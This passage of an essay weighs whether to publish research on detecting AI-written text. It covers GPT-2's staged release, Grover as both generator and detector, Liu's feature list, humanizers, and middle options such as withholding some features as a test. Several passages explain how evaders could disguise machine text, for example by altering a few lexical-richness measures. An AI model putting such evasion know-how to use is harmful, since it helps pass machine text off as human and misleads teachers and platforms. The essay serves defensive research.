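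OpenAI's staff also watched online forums for signs of misuse. They found people discussing misuse, mostly with little technical understanding, but very few explicit plans and no clear sharing of malicious code. This evidence is weaker than it looks because governments and organised criminals don't plan their operations on public forums, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. The largest version was also still unreleased, so the forums mainly showed what people did with smaller ones.

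The delay could not have lasted much longer. Two students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2, partly to show how easy it was, and a student in Munich made another but decided not to publish it. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because motivated people could rebuild the model from what OpenAI had already published.

With the largest version, OpenAI released a detector that could identify its text with about 95% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that releasing the detector could help evaders as well as researchers, but they didn't estimate which it would help more. They also doubted that detectors would be enough in the long run, since a good enough model would reproduce the statistics of human writing. They expected websites to rely more on metadata, such as how long someone took to write a text or how many accounts share an internet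 address. An evader could still leave those traces even if they knew every feature of AI text.

### Grover and the case for release

Grover, the University of Washington's model, writes complete news articles on request, including the headline and author names. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) had it rewrite propaganda and asked people to rate how trustworthy the articles seemed, from 1 to 3. The human-written propaganda averaged 2.19 and Grover's versions averaged 2.42.

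Zellers and colleagues then turned Grover into a detector by training it on 5,000 of its own articles and 5,000 written by humans. It classified about 92% of articles correctly. They concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, and that people would have little protection if developers kept such generators private.

Model size explains much of that result. The table shows how accurately several detectors distinguished human-written articles from ones generated by the largest Grover model.

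| Model behind the detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% |

The largest Grover beat the best rival by 21.5 percentage points, but it was more than four times the rival's size. Between models of equal size, the gap was 9.4 points at 355 million parameters and 3.6 points at 124 million.

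In OpenAI's tests, a detector based on RoBERTa, a model that reads text but isn't built to write it, even did better than one based on a GPT-2 of the same size. The Grover team's case for release, however, depends on the best detector also being a generator. On the project's web page, *Grover* (2019), the team accepted that a strong detector would be a strong generator too. If a model like RoBERTa works as well, a developer can release the detector and keep the generator private. The two groups tested different models on different kinds of text, so neither result settles the question.

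Detector builders can also make substantial progress with sample texts. When a detector had been trained on only a few articles from the largest Grover, adding articles from a smaller version raised its accuracy from about 50%, no better than guessing, to around 78%. OpenAI published samples from all four versions of GPT-2 in May 2019, months before it released the two largest, so detector builders had training data before evaders had those two models.

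Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing generators helped defence, but objected that it also enables misuse and that no defence is perfect. Grover's own detector, for example, needed retraining to catch the kind of article it had let through. Zellers and colleagues report that a similar kind of selection worked poorly on very long texts, so the danger may have been smaller for full-length articles. Still, the defence depended on somebody collecting the new text and retraining the detector, which releasing the model doesn't ensure.

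The team at first gave the largest Grover only to researchers who applied, and over 30 groups received it. They released it to everyone in September 2019. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, Rowan Zellers argued that such models weren't yet good enough to do much damage without a lot of human labour. He added that a serious propagandist could train a larger one anyway, since the largest Grover had cost only about $35,000, and that researchers needed the model itself to study attacks and defences.

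The first of these reasons no longer holds. Models in 2019 struggled to keep a whole article coherent, but current ones do it easily. The cost argument is stronger, and it applies even better to Liu's list, because counting features in a model's output costs far less than training a model.

Some arguments for openness seem to favour publishing a model whether or not it is dangerous, so they never give a reason to withhold one. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI for delaying publication, arguing that these models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason to share them.

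### Liu's claim that defenders gain more

In a single sentence on evasion, Liu writes that knowing which features grow and which fade "could theoretically inform detection-evasion strategies", but is "more directly useful for improving detectors and designing robust training pipelines". Supporting the claim that detectors gain more than evaders requires evidence about both.

The paper's argument that publishing helps defenders is based on two untested proposals: the panel of features sorted by depth and the advice to train on clause-rich text. It offers no evidence about evaders, and nobody used the list to disguise a text in any experiment.

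A fair test would measure a detector with and without the list, on ordinary AI text and on text from a writer who had also seen the list. Suppose publication raises the share of ordinary AI texts that the detector catches by g percentage points and lowers the share of disguised ones by l. If a share d of all AI text is disguised, the overall change is

change in AI text caught = (1 − d) × g − d × l

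If g is 5 and l is 15, which are invented values, detectors gain more than they lose as long as less than a quarter of AI text is disguised. The same list could therefore help a company that filters web pages and harm a school where many students use humanizers. Publication might also increase d by prompting more people to disguise their text.

"Theoretically" is too weak a word, because evaders were already using lists like Liu's, even if nobody had used Liu's own. By January 2026, the Humanizer plugin had turned Wikipedia's guide into instructions for a model.

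"More directly" is harder to assess. If it means that defenders need fewer extra steps, it isn't obviously true of detector builders, who, like evaders, lack the features' rates in human writing. It is true of developers who monitor their own models, because they can compare each version with an earlier one, as the table does. Liu's claim is therefore better supported for training pipelines than for detectors.

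Liu recommends "depth-aware data curation" to stop models from losing passives, questions and subjunctives. This doesn't address evasion, and if it worked, it might even make detection harder, since a model that kept these structures would probably write more like a person.

Liu could have made a better argument, that publishing the results changes little because all five models are public and anyone with modest equipment can repeat the experiment. The ethics statement mentions the public models but doesn't draw that conclusion.

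### Mimicry and humanization in two other papers

El Attar and colleagues are more open about the risk. They warn that people could use their findings to build tools that imitate human writing better, and they call for a community effort to guard against this. They also point out, citing one 2024 study, that models still struggle to control individual features precisely, though they call this an open question.

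Newer evidence is mixed. GPT-5.4 almost stopped using em-dashes when told to, while GPT-4.1 kept using them. But when Dugan and colleagues had a model edit out one feature at a time, the detector's score often didn't change as they expected.

An evader may not need precise control of many features. Most of the reliability of El Attar and colleagues' classifier on unfamiliar text comes from three measures of lexical richness, so changing only those might be enough. The researchers don't settle whether this would work, and they note that changing a text's vocabulary could also disturb its grammar and meaning, which would show up in other features. Their finding that so few measures matter is probably more useful to an evader than the full list of 284 features, but they don't discuss it in their ethics statement.

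They also list benefits, including software that suggests how to reword a text to fit a desired style. A humanizer does much the same, with human writing as the desired style. Whether this is help or deception depends on what the writer tells the reader, which researchers cannot control by publishing more or less about features.

Russell and colleagues built a humanizer. Their ethics statement covers the readers' consent and pay, and the risk of misinformation when people pass AI text off as human. In it, the researchers say they don't want to "endorse or facilitate deceptive uses of AI", but they don't mention that others could use the humanizer or the guidebook behind it.

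Their justification appears in the main text instead, where they call for more public research on humanization. They argue that better methods would challenge detectors but also provide better data for training them. Their results support this only slightly, since training on humanizers' output helped Pangram catch just two more of the guided articles.

Creo and Ranganath's detector is a better example, because it learned partly from the readers' explanations that Russell and colleagues released. But humanizer companies can download the same explanations. Russell and colleagues measured how the guidebook affected both detectors and evaders. They have much better evidence than Liu or El Attar and colleagues on which side benefits more, yet they say the least about it in their ethics statement.

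Of the five works in the table, two concern release decisions from 2019 and three are recent studies of AI text. All bear closely on whether to publish a list like Liu's, so they aren't a representative sample of what researchers in the field write.

| Work | Discusses evasion | Evidence on who gains | Limits on release | Safeguard offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman and colleagues | Yes, including use of their own detector | Forum monitoring, partners' studies, tests of detectors | Larger models delayed by up to nine months | Samples and a detector for researchers |
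| Zellers and colleagues | Yes | Tests of Grover as writer and as detector | Largest model at first only on request | Grover as a detector, with human checks |
| Liu | Yes, in one sentence | None | None on the feature list | Data curation, which doesn't address evasion |
| El Attar and colleagues | Yes, as mimicry | One citation on how hard control is | None on the code | A general call for safeguards |
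| Russell and colleagues | In the experiments, not the ethics statement | Tests of writers and detectors with the guidebook | None on the data and code | More public research on humanization |

The 2019 teams said more about their decisions to publish partly because a model that writes fake news on request is a greater risk than a table of 17 features. For the same reason, it would be unreasonable to expect forum monitoring and legal agreements from Liu, but a single test of the central claim would have been proportionate.

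### Choices between full publication and silence

Researchers can publish some of their work and withhold the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a range of possible outputs, from basic results to detailed ones, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools. They suggest that researchers could put extra work into defensive tools and favor them when deciding what to release, or share some material only with other scientists.

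Liu could have reported only the general finding, that deep structures tend to fade faster than shallow ones, and left out the numbers. That would have done little to hinder evaders, because the percentages describe small, old models after ten rounds of self-training and can't be used as targets for a current chatbot's text. But without the numbers, other researchers couldn't have checked the claim or seen that the pattern is weak in GPT-2 and that several features change direction from one model to the next. Leaving out the names of the features would hide more from evaders, but teachers and detector builders would also learn almost nothing.

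Delay makes sense when defenders can use the time. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, criticised OpenAI's timetable, pointing out that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Researchers with a list of features could tell detector companies first and publish a month or two later. The companies might gain little, since they train on examples, while teachers and editors would have to wait for a description they could use immediately. Lists also go out of date. "Delve" was a strong sign of AI in CHI papers but became useless within two years, so a nine-month delay would have lost much of its usefulness.

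A more promising idea is to hold back a few features as a test. Suppose researchers find 20 features that separate a model's text from human writing, publish 15 and keep five secret. If only the published 15 later move towards human rates in suspicious text, evaders have probably read the list. If all 20 move together, a new model is the more likely cause. The test would help tell these two causes apart, which was hard to do when "delve" declined.

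The researchers would have to choose the secret features at random, because otherwise the two groups might differ from the start. They would also have to record their choices with someone independent. Liu didn't do this for the five extra features in the self-training study, so readers have only Liu's word that the depths came before the measurements. Anyone can count the secret features in a model's output, so the test would last only until somebody else published them. Even so, it would take detector builders little effort and might produce evidence that no existing study has.

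Access on request suits models and datasets better than lists of features. Solaiman and colleagues found that each agreement took detailed negotiation, and that sharing with more partners raised the risk of a leak. They proposed vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms. Stability AI offered only hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the model's weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A table of features would be even harder to contain because it fits in an email, and teachers would be unlikely to apply for it. Access on request is more reasonable for a large collection of disguised texts, which detector builders need for training and few other people have an honest use for.

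Authors could also release a detector with the list, so that defenders have a working tool immediately. But evaders could check their text against it, and Dugan and colleagues' experiment suggests that a detector that explains its verdicts would help evaders more than a list would. A hosted detector with usage limits would reveal less. Zellers objected to a similar compromise for Grover, arguing that restricted access would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research on defences.

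A public detector can remain useful even when it misses most disguised text. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that the Grover detector then missed most of the model's output but almost never flagged human text. They pointed out that a few flags could still expose an account that posts a lot. Suppose a detector flags 2% of AI articles and 0.1% of human ones, and that its mistakes are independent. An account with 200 articles would have about a 91% chance of getting at least two flags if a machine wrote them all, and about a 2% chance if people did. Such a detector could help a social media company look for networks of fake accounts, but it would not help a teacher with one essay.

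It is also unclear who should choose among these options. Zellers complained in The Gradient that vetting applicants took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules on its own, so another group could have chosen different ones. He suggested that reviewers might study the code from a smaller model and vote on whether the researchers should release the full one. For a paper about features, reviewers could ask for something simpler, a test that gives the list of features to both a writer and a detector and reports how each performs.
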